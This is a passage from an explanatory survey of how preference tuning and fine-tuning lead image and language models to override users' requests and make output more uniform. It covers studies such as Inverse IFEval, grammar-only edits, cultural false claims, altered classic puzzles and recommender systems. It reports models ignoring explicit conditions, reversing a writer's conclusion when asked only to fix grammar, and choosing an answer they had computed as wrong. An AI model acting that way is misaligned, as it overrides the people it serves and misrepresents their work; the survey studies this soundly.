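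Some developers now reward faithfulness to the prompt separately from looks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference reward, which doesn't explicitly check the prompt, with one score for including the requested content and another for leaving out unwanted additions. Its preference data include about five million votes on images from more than 100 models. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) goes further in principle, treating a beautiful image that ignores the prompt as a failure and using an alignment reward that ignores beauty. But its training also includes a portrait reward for facial attractiveness, so a user who asks for a plain, tired face still depends on the alignment reward outweighing the portrait reward.

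## Language models asked to break convention or leave a text alone

Language models can fail to follow instructions in the same way as the image generators that returned polished pictures to people who wanted flawed ones. A user asks for advice without a list and gets a list, or asks for corrected grammar and gets a different argument. These failures are often easier to identify than those in image composition, since anyone can see whether an answer contains a list.

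### Training habits in reverse

IFEval, the test of checkable rules used on the Olmo 3 models, rewards compliance with rules that mostly fit a model's training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests compliance with instructions that go against that training. The researchers, from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, identified conventions in the example answers that developers use for SFT, such as correct spelling and well-commented code, and reversed them to get eight types of question. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and experts reviewed the results. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

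The table shows English scores in percent for OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one with written reasoning (Thinking) and one without (Instruct).

| What the test checks | o3-high | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code without comments, or advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 73 | 64 | 40 |
| Making a set number of typos | 88 | 57 | 36 |
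| Getting a set number of easy questions wrong | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Following only the last of several changing instructions | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Answering from a passage that contains a false claim | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| Noticing that a classic-looking problem has a trivial answer | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Pointing out that a question has no right option | 57 | 6 | 35 |
| All questions | 76 | 54 | 40 |

The first row combines two types because the published question counts match the overall scores only if one of the tables swaps their labels. Across all 22 models, English scores ranged from 30.4 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a smaller model, to 75.7 for o3-high.

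Some of these requests resemble things people want. Many programmers prefer code without comments, and many readers dislike lists. People change their minds halfway through a message, and a teacher may need a passage with mistakes for pupils to find. But few users need exactly five wrong answers out of ten, or one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. The researchers compare the requests to IQ test questions, which nobody meets in daily life but which may measure a general ability, and don't claim that the requests are useful in themselves. Code without comments and advice without lists, probably the most lifelike types, make up only 28 percent of the questions, so the overall score is a weak guide to how often ordinary users get what they ask for.

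The questions with no right option are otherwise ordinary multiple-choice questions. They contain no unusual request, and the model should point out the mistake. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose 45 grams anyway.

Reasoning helped overall. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 14 points higher than the Instruct version in English and 27 points higher in Chinese. The largest English gain was on giving deliberately wrong answers, where a model that drafts its answer first can count how many it has got wrong. The two versions are separate releases, so differences in training may also explain part of the gap, but ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored higher with reasoning switched on than off. When no option was right, however, the Thinking versions of both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B did much worse than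 the Instruct versions in both languages.

Later models have improved only a little. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9 for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2. Differences of a few points mean little, because results for the same model vary between reports. GPT-5 scores 78.9 in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), but its English and Chinese scores in the original study average about 75. ByteDance helped create the test, so its own models' high scores call for some caution. Neither document covers the models of late 2026.

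The models seem able to do many of the tasks they fail. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models tested scored close to 90 or higher. Some of those successes must be luck, since a model that miscounts its typos will sometimes produce the right number. Still, a user who sees only one answer may get a conventional one from a model that could have done what they asked.

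The researchers blame SFT, citing the low scores of the Qwen Instruct models, which they describe as fine-tuned. But the high-scoring models were also fine-tuned. The study includes no base models or checkpoints from between training stages, so it can't separate the effects of SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Adding base models might not be enough to separate them, because base models follow instructions of any kind less reliably.

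### Asked for grammar, given a rewrite

A request to leave a text mostly alone is ordinary, but it conflicts with models' habit of producing a complete and polished answer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can limit their edits. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received feedback from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, finish the essay or expand it.

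The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a short way in many different directions. All three models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, into an area where none of the human essays lay. The shift was largest when the models finished or expanded an essay, but it was still substantial when their task was to correct only the grammar.

These results come from two-dimensional plots, which can mislead, as they did with the supposed two clusters of time metaphors. But Abdulhai and colleagues found the same pattern with other embedding models, and simple word counts also support it. When told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjective use by 40 to 87 percent. The students, who were free to change anything, typically changed their use of each part of speech by less than 5 percent.

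Some edits reversed what the writer meant. One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could enjoy the cars' advantages. The new argument doesn't make sense, because the country has less reason to wait if the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits.

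It is less clear how often this happens. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent but give examples instead of counts. A more formal tone can also shift a text's embedding without changing its argument.

The expert feedback may also have made the instruction less clear, as it might have for a human editor. It covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar also received suggestions for larger improvements. But the feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without it.

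### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40 percent of their text, including 12 who had it write none. The other 27 were heavy users.

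GPT-4o sorted the essays by position and classed heavy users' essays as neutral 68.9 percent more often than those of the group without a model. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Light users' essays looked much like those written without a model.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it, so the random assignment doesn't show that the model caused the neutrality. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and would have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, although including the light users would dilute any effect.

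Even if the model did make the essay neutral, it didn't necessarily override the user's intent. Someone who pastes in the question and asks for an essay hasn't stated a position, so a balanced answer is a reasonable default.

The satisfaction ratings may matter more for preference tuning. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without a model, despite the loss of voice. If raters react the same way, asking them only which text is better will do little to discourage this kind of rewriting.

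### When the host wants shoes on

Training a model to correct one fault can make it override legitimate requests. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) started with models that too readily accepted claims in their prompts, and wrote 9,261 scenarios about customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped birthday present, which the host customarily puts aside to open later. The prompt could include a false claim, such as that people there open presents straight away.

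The three models tested, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, usually accepted the false claim. The Llama model gave the answer that fits the real custom only 18 percent of the time, the Gemma model 16 percent and the Qwen model 43 percent. In many of these cases, the models could answer correctly without the claim. Among scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when told only the country, it still gave the correct answer 26 percent of the time when the false claim was added. When the researchers blocked the model's internal access to the claim, that rose to 89 percent.

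How a claim was presented also made a large difference. In a smaller sample, Qwen resisted 48 percent of false claims stated without a source, 5 percent of those attributed to a guide to local customs, and 91 percent of those the user expressed doubt about.

Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on answers written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When a prompt contained a false claim, the example answer corrected it. The fine-tuning raised resistance to between 85 and 92 percent, and to similar levels for countries that didn't appear in the training data.

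But people sometimes want others to break with custom. To test this, the researchers turned false claims into sincere requests from people in the scenarios, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. The considerate thing is to do what the person asks. The table shows how often the models recommended doing so across 500 such prompts.

| Model | Before training | After training to correct false claims |
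|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 84.1% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 25.6% |

A version of Llama fine-tuned on the same scenarios without false claims still followed 71.9 percent of requests, so it is fairly clear that the examples with false claims caused most of the drop, rather than fine-tuning on customs in general. In those examples, a prompt that departed from custom was always wrong, so training did not require the models to distinguish a mistaken claim about a country from one person's wish. HPSv3 may have learned to give ugly pictures low scores in a similar way.

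Arif and colleagues fixed the problem by adding 4,491 requests to Llama's training data, each with an example answer that followed the request and mentioned that the usual custom was different. The retrained model followed all 500 test requests. Its resistance to false claims about a country fell from about 85 to 83 percent when the prompt named the country, and from 80 to 67 percent when it didn't.

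A score of 100 percent may partly reflect how similar the requests were. All of them had a recognizable form and were sincere, so the model could have learned to obey anything that looked like a request. Arif and colleagues didn't test other phrasings or false claims disguised as requests, and they tried the repair only on Llama. The model also mentioned the usual custom in 99 percent of its answers, which could annoy someone who already knows it. The repair does show that a model can resist false claims without the override. The first training set lacked examples of when to depart from custom.

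### Rabbits that can't breed

A model can also apply a familiar solution instead of solving the problem the user set. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. Their set contains 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles based on ten classics. (This is a different team from the one that asked GPT-4o for a 70–30 split.)

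One puzzle modifies the old problem in which rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence. It makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this version as too trivial, reinterpreted the pair as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci numbers. Another prompt explicitly said that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated the "not" as a typo and solved that puzzle.

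The researchers compared models that reason at length with versions of the same models, or closely related ones, that don't. The table shows the share of puzzles each model got right.

| Model or pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
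| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

Long reasoning clearly hurt three of the models, but it made little difference to the DeepSeek pair or to Gemini, and QwQ did better than its relative. The paper's title is therefore too broad, and all of these models are now old.

The study checks whether a model misunderstood the altered condition or understood it and then ignored it. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether they took account of the condition. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, 96 percent of puzzle answers passed this check, but only 38 percent of those reached the right conclusion. So when the model ignored the condition, it had usually noticed it first. The check is generous, since an answer could pass if only part of its reasoning reflected the condition, but the gap is too wide for misreading to be the main cause of the wrong answers.

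Jang and colleagues found three patterns in the failed reasoning. Models produced many alternative interpretations of a simple condition, assumed that the user had made a typing or translation error, or attended to only part of the instructions. Someone who posts a famous problem with one odd word may well have mistyped it, but a user who writes that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi has made clear that the change is deliberate.

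Telling Qwen3-32B to trust the prompt helped somewhat. The best of three such hints raised its score on altered AIME maths competition problems from 30 to 43 percent without lowering its score on the originals. Cutting its reasoning short raised the score on altered problems to 51 percent but lowered the score on the originals from 73 to 29 percent. To use this method well, users would have to know in advance whether a problem was unusual.

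This seems to contradict *Inverse IFEval*, where reasoning mostly helped. The difference may be how explicitly the user asks for something odd. A request for three typos is clearly deliberate, and reasoning helps the model count them. A single strange condition in a famous problem looks more like an accident, and long reasoning gives the model more opportunities to dismiss it as a mistake.

Jang and colleagues associate the problem with reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that they didn't identify which part of the training causes it, and their comparisons can't show this. The models without long reasoning, labeled "base" in the tables, had already been through assistant training. Qwen3 can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so comparing its scores shows the effect of writing out the reasoning, not of a training stage. Training on checkable answers could still contribute,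 since the standard method for a famous problem nearly always earns the reward. Raters' preferences are a less likely cause, because few people would rate a wrong answer to a puzzle above a correct one.

### Habit, taste, inability and misreading

Failures that look alike in a score can have different causes, as some of the answers printed in *Inverse IFEval* show. Claude Opus 4 was asked to put three typos in its last sentence but included four ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"). It was clearly trying to comply, so it miscounted rather than overrode the instruction.

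GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was told to describe 23 high-protein foods and strictly avoid bullet points, and it produced a numbered list. It may have fallen back on its usual layout, or it may have taken the ban literally, since numbers aren't bullets. Forbidding lists of any kind would help distinguish these explanations. Doubao-1.6's result is also ambiguous. The model was told that it could "only answer 1 correctly" out of five easy questions and got all five right, but the wording could be read as a prediction instead of an instruction.

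The explanation with the best evidence is that models learn the habit from examples. Arif and colleagues created an override through supervised fine-tuning alone, compared it with similar training that lacked the corrections, and removed it with more examples. This is a controlled test of one cause, though the examples were far narrower than those used to train a commercial assistant.

Raters' taste could plausibly explain some of the other failures. Raters tend to favour certain formatting, which could encourage lists, and they might prefer the formal, impersonal prose that models substituted for the students' own. But developers' example answers often have the same qualities, so researchers can't tell from a finished model's outputs which influence mattered more.

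None of these four studies isolates the effect of preference tuning. *Inverse IFEval* and Abdulhai and colleagues tested only finished models, Jang and colleagues compared ways of reasoning, and Arif and colleagues used SFT. The closest evidence for text is still Dierking and colleagues' experiment with one-sided training on cultural dilemmas. It suggests that preference tuning can cause overrides in language models, but the share of overrides it causes in ordinary use is unknown.

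## Recommender systems and writing assistants across many users

Each person's choices can become more varied while different people's choices become more alike. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) describes a platform with four users and four items. At first, each user plays a different item. Then a recommender system, software that picks what to show each user, leads all four to play both items A and B. Each user now plays two items instead of one, but the group plays only two instead of four. The reverse change would narrow each person's choices while widening the group's.

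| What the four users play | Items per user | Items across the group | Overlap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item each: A, B, C or D | 1 | 4 | none |
| All play A and B | 2 | 2 | complete |
| All play A, B, C and D | 4 | 4 | complete |

In the last row, total demand spreads evenly over all four items even though the users are identical. Some researchers measure how evenly demand spreads and others measure how much users differ, so two studies of "diversity across the population" may be about different things.

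Overlap can also grow because people consume more. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people who took up Spotify played a wider range of music, which by itself made any two listeners more likely to have something in common. Adjusted for this wider range, their listening became less alike.

A writing assistant's suggestion may likewise be new to the writer who gets it, even if every other writer got the same one. When many people's works or choices become more alike, researchers call it homogenization.

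### Learning from choices the system has shaped

A recommender learns people's tastes from their clicks, but people tend to click on whatever it puts at the top of the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item. The users knew almost exactly how much they would like each item, but its place in the list also affected their choice. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the top item only if it appealed to them more than six times as much.

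The loop starts when a user picks an item partly because it is near the top of a list. The system records the choice as evidence of the user's taste. When it retrains, it ranks similar items higher for that user and for others it classifies as similar, and they all choose those items more often.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender. One recommends the most popular items, another uses the attributes of items the user chose before, and a third uses the choices of the user's friends. The fourth, matrix factorization, infers hidden dimensions of taste from all users' choices. For comparison, they also simulated an ideal recommender that knows each user's true tastes. They then measured how many items each user had in common with the most similar other user.

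When the systems trained only once, users became slightly more alike for a while, then their similarity returned to the level under the ideal recommender. With retraining at every step, all four systems made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users who benefited less from their choices generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the feedback loop harms people with minority tastes the most.

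The comparison between training once and retraining is confounded because the systems that trained once learned from 50 steps of choices made without a working recommender, while the retrained systems started after only ten. The loop may also be avoidable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted recorded choices differently to correct for the recommender's influence, and found that this could make users less alike and serve them better.

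### Trials in shops and on streaming services

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyzed an experiment on a large retailer's Canadian website, which randomly assigned visitors to three groups for two weeks in August 2013. One group saw no recommendations, another saw products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item, and the third saw products also bought by people who had bought it. The data cover about 1.1 million users and 82,290 products.

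Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales. Lee and Hosanagar measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product category sells equally and close to 1 when a few categories account for nearly all sales. The coefficient was higher in both groups that saw recommendations (p < 0.001), and highest for recommendations based on purchases. Niche products still sold more than they did without recommendations, but popular ones gained more. For example, if a niche product rose from 10 sales to 12 while a popular one rose from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of their combined sales would fall from 9 to 7 percent.

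Individual shoppers' choices did not clearly narrow. Recommendations helped people explore new products but led similar people to the same ones, like the users who all ended up with A and B. The individual result is weak evidence, though, because the measure could hardly change. Fewer than 2 percent of users bought anything, most buyers bought one item, and the average individual Gini coefficient for purchases was about 0.998 in every group.

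The Spotify trial that Holtz and colleagues ran in spring 2019 found nearly the reverse. The 852,937 subscribers in the trial had never played a podcast on the service, and all of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the ten based mainly on each person's music listening. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

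The personalized shelf raised podcast streams per user by 29 percent. Among people who played any podcast, each person's range of categories was 11.5 percent narrower than in the other group, while the differences between listeners were 6 percent greater. The personalized shelf also led more people to try podcasts, and these newcomers may have sampled less, which could explain some of the narrowing. But when Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, the range narrowed by about the same amount.

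These two trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The retailer compared recommendations with an empty space, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with popular ones. People who all see the same ten hits will listen alike, so Spotify's comparison favored personalization. The measures also differ. Lee and Hosanagar measured how evenly sales spread over product categories, and Holtz and colleagues measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average. A recommender could make people more alike than they would be without one, but less alike than a bestseller list would.

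In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) compared the songs listeners picked for themselves with the songs Spotify picked for them. Using a month of listening by over 100 million subscribers, they measured how spread out each user's songs were in an embedding that places songs close together if they often appear in the same playlists. For the vast majority of users, self-picked songs were more spread out than songs from personalized playlists, radio and other programmed sources. Users whose listening broadened over a year tended to shift away from programmed listening.

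This is consistent with the narrowing in the podcast trial, but it doesn't show that recommendations cause narrowing. As Anderson and colleagues point out, people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something new. The programmed sources also included playlists by human editors, so algorithms can't explain the whole difference.

More recent evidence from Netflix suggests that better algorithms can spread demand out. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report a trial with 8.6 million subscribers from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group and gave the other each update as it came out. The updates increased viewing and moved it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

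Aridor and colleagues explain this with a simple model. When a recommender has too little evidence that someone would like a less popular title, it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm needs less evidence, so it can match more people with moderately popular titles. Obscure titles still produce too little data and have too small an audience for the improvement to matter much.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how viewing would change if Netflix went back to older methods. A statistical model fitted to two million US users predicts that matrix factorization, which Netflix used a decade earlier, would cut viewing by 4 percent, and recommending by popularity alone would cut it by 12 percent. Both changes would make viewing much less varied. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16 percent and add hardly any variety.

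Netflix employed or paid everyone who worked on these two studies. Both studies only compare one recommender with another, so they don't contradict the retail trial, which tested an older kind of algorithm against showing no recommendations.

| Study | Compared with | One person's choices | Choices across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, shopping | no recommendations | no clear change | more concentrated |
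| Anderson and colleagues, music | the same people's own picks | narrower | not measured |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | popular podcasts | narrower | less alike |
| Aridor and colleagues, films and series | an older version of the system | not the focus | less concentrated |

### Calibrated recommendation

A recommender can narrow someone's choices even if it predicts their tastes perfectly. Suppose 70 percent of the films a person watches are romances and 30 percent are action films. If the system fills each of ten places with the kind of film the person is most likely to watch next, it will recommend ten romances and no action films. Preference tuning with a weak KL penalty has a similar effect when raters split 60–40 between two kinds of output and the tuned model produces the more popular kind 98 percent of the time.

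Calibrated recommendation, which Harald Steck of Netflix proposed in 2018, aims to match the mix of genres in a person's history. If that history is 70% romance and 30% action, a list of ten films should contain about seven romances and three action films. The system still favors films with high predicted scores, but it penalizes lists whose genre mix departs from the person's history. As a result, some films in the list usually have slightly lower predicted scores than the films they replace.

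In *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) found that Spotify recommenders optimized for user satisfaction achieved it but reduced diversity. They concluded that developers need to build diversity in explicitly, and considered four kinds of method for doing so.

Calibration protects a person's smaller interests, but it doesn't guarantee that different people get different recommendations. Two people with the same mix of genres could still get the same ten films. Calibration also relies on each person's history, which earlier recommendations may already have narrowed.

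### Essays with a base model and with a tuned one

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is a study of writing assistants that is especially relevant to preference tuning because it includes a base model. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to write short opinion essays on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003, a version of InstructGPT tuned on human feedback. With either model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. This gave 100 essays of each kind.

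Writers used the two models about equally. When they asked for suggestions, they accepted one about 70 percent of the time, and each model wrote roughly a third of the text. To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of the lists overlapped between essays on the same topic.

| | Written alone | With base model | With tuned model |
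|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, at one of the cut-offs used | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the tuned model overlapped about 8 percent more than those written alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The base model had no significant effect on overlap, but essays written with it fell between the other two groups on every row of the table, so a larger study might have found a small effect.

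The software recorded every keystroke, which let Padmakumar and He separate the writers' own words from the model's. The five-word phrases that people typed themselves were no more repetitive with a model than without one. The extra similarity came from the tuned model's text. Its five suggestions also resembled one another more than the base model's did, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11, so writers had less variety to choose from.

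This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, and that having an assistant doesn't automatically make people write alike. It is weaker evidence about the effect of raters' preferences, because the tuned model had also been through SFT and no group wrote with a model that had been through SFT alone. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety in stories and opinions happened during SFT.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

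An assistant can improve each piece of writing and still make the pieces more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no help, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered ideas.

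When writers had access to five ideas, raters scored their stories 8 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how suitable and publishable a story was. The gains went mostly to writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Among the low scorers, access to five ideas raised ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 27 percent.

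Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were also closer in meaning to the other stories in their group. Similarity rose by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale when writers were offered one idea and by 0.7 points when they were offered up to five. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of stories written without help spanned only 8.1 points. Offering more ideas barely reduced the similarity, perhaps because GPT-4's ideas were alike or because writers who could request five requested only 2.5 on average.

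Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains by using the model while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories. Like preference data, the ratings don't capture this narrowing, because a rater who reads six stories can notice that one is well written but not that hundreds of others resemble it. Training a model on these ratings would reward the assisted stories without penalizing their similarity.

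The experiment doesn't show that tuning caused the similarity, because it included only one model. It also had no group that received ideas written by people, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to GPT-4. Any small pool of ideas shared among many writers could make their stories more alike. But the result probably isn't limited to this task. A 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, covering 19 studies, is titled *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous*.

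### Rewriting and the range of styles

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for homogenization in writing outside the laboratory. Their study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts, mostly stories from Reddit, local news articles from Patch and computer science abstracts from the research paper site arXiv. For each month from 2018, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied in complexity and used a detection program to estimate how many a language model had written.

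After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variation in complexity declined in all three collections, but the published estimates show a significant immediate drop only for local news. Variation in the research abstracts was already falling and then fell faster, while variation in the Reddit stories began a slow decline after the release. Both the paper and Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), nevertheless describe a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared.

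The link to AI use also varies across the collections. Past levels of AI use helped predict changes in variation for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for local news, the only collection with a sudden drop. On Reddit, the best prediction used the previous 20 months of data, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months. The timing is suggestive, but changes in who posts and what they post could also have contributed.

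A controlled test gives better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. According to the paper's abstract, rewriting reduced variation in complexity across these 2,000 texts by 21 to 50 percent.

The main results cover 12 comparisons, across three models, two sources of text and two instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its syntax and grammar. Variation fell significantly in ten of them, including one fall of about 18 percent, slightly outside the reported range. The largest fall, about 50 percent, came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit texts. But when the same model corrected the grammar of research abstracts, their variation rose by 23 percent. Even with the same instruction, a model can evidently make one kind of text more uniform and another more varied.

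Judging by their embeddings, the rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, but embeddings can match closely even when a conclusion has been reversed, as might happen when AI edits a single essay. The changes in style also removed clues about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess traits such as age group, political affiliation and personality from people's original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Their F1 scores fell by about 0.05 to 0.09. For age group, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, hardly better than the 0.24 expected from guessing.

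After rewriting, the programs' errors leaned toward labeling authors as older, male or Democratic. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the test itself, because the programs had learned only from unedited text. A program trained on rewritten text might find clues that remained. The test's instructions were also neutral, leaving the style to the models without asking them to preserve the author's voice, so the results concern variety in writing more than models overriding users' intent.

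### How far the comparison with recommenders holds

A recommender selects from works that already exist, and someone who dislikes its selection can usually search for another title, as many Spotify listeners do. A generator makes the work, so a user who wants an unusual story has to ask for one, and the model may override the request. No shopper in the recommender studies ordered one product and received another, so these studies provide evidence about variety across many users but very little about whether a system follows a user's request.

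A generator that gives everyone the same default also differs from a personalized recommender. It is more like the podcast trial's shelf of popular podcasts, though even that shelf varied by age, gender and country. The trial therefore gives some reason to expect a shared default to make people more alike than a personal one would. It also suggests that personalizing the default has a drawback, since personalized recommendations narrowed each listener's own range. An assistant that learned a writer's habits might make that writer less like others but more repetitive.

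The closest parallel to a generator giving a typical picture or story in response to a vague prompt is the recommender in Aridor and colleagues' model, which offers something popular when it can't tell what someone wants. Both are reasonable guesses. But a recommender has to infer most of what it knows from past behaviour, while a prompt can state what the user wants, so the generator doesn't have to guess.

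The Netflix results may also suggest what better reward models would achieve. Improvements to Netflix's recommender helped moderately popular titles but did little for the rarest, which generate the least data. Unusual requests are also scarce in preference data, so collecting more ordinary comparisons might help people with somewhat unusual tastes long before it helps anyone who wants an ugly picture. This is a guess based on one company's films and series.

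### A loop through preference data

Preference tuning has both parts of the feedback loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated. Raters choose between existing models' outputs, and later models learn from those choices. If users have grown used to polished output, their choices might push the next model further toward polish.

A recommender treats a click as evidence that the user likes the item, whereas a reward model learns from the difference between two outputs. If both outputs are sharp photographs, choosing one reveals nothing about whether the rater likes sharpness. Comparisons among polished pictures may therefore leave a reward model without information about blur, but give it no new reason to penalize blur. The model would learn to reward more polish only if raters kept choosing the more polished picture.

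Training a model to imitate top-rated outputs, as with text-davinci-002, lacks this protection. The model learns all the features of those outputs, including ones that every candidate shared and that raters therefore did not select for. Repeating this training would more closely resemble the loop in the simulation.

The loop would be stronger if polished output also changed people's tastes. That is plausible if raters have the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe. As polished output became more familiar, raters could mark down departures from it more heavily.

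The evidence that exposure changes tastes is weak. In parts of the app that the podcast trial hadn't changed, people with the personalized shelf also played a slightly narrower range of categories (3.3 percent). Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations can affect preferences. But the same pattern would appear if people found podcasts on the shelf and later returned to them through the search page. Anderson and colleagues found that the breadth of a person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between measurements a year apart. The writers in Padmakumar and He's study also kept their own phrasing when they worked with a model, although they used it only briefly.

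Another feedback loop could operate through training data rather than raters. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that as model outputs enter the data for later models, rare words and forms become rarer with each generation. Padmakumar and He raise the same concern about essays written with an assistant. If successive models became less varied, researchers would need to separate the effect of training on model outputs from any change in raters' preferences.

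None of these studies measures a loop through preference data. Researchers could start by asking heavy users of image generators and people who seldom see generated pictures to judge the same pairs of images, including some for prompts that ask for blur or darkness. If heavy users liked polish more, that would be consistent with the loop, but people who like polish may also be more likely to use generators. To rule that out, they could randomly assign people to see either polished pictures or a wider mix for several weeks, then train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons.

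The reward models would need testing on fresh comparisons from people outside both groups. Chaney and colleagues warn that recorded choices favour systems similar to the one that shaped them, so a reward model trained on the polished group's choices could look accurate when tested on more of that group's choices. Developers could check the effect of limited options with less work by adding rougher base-model outputs to the pairs that raters see and measuring whether the resulting reward model scores responses to unusual requests differently.

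## What writers and artists report

Artists and writers can explain what they wanted from a picture or a poem, whereas recommender logs record only what people chose. Their explanations make it easier to tell whether a model followed their request. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 3 in early 2024. The group included poets, painters, sculptors and textile artists. For five weeks, the researchers logged the artists' prompts and held weekly workshops to discuss the results.

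### Pictures that look too finished

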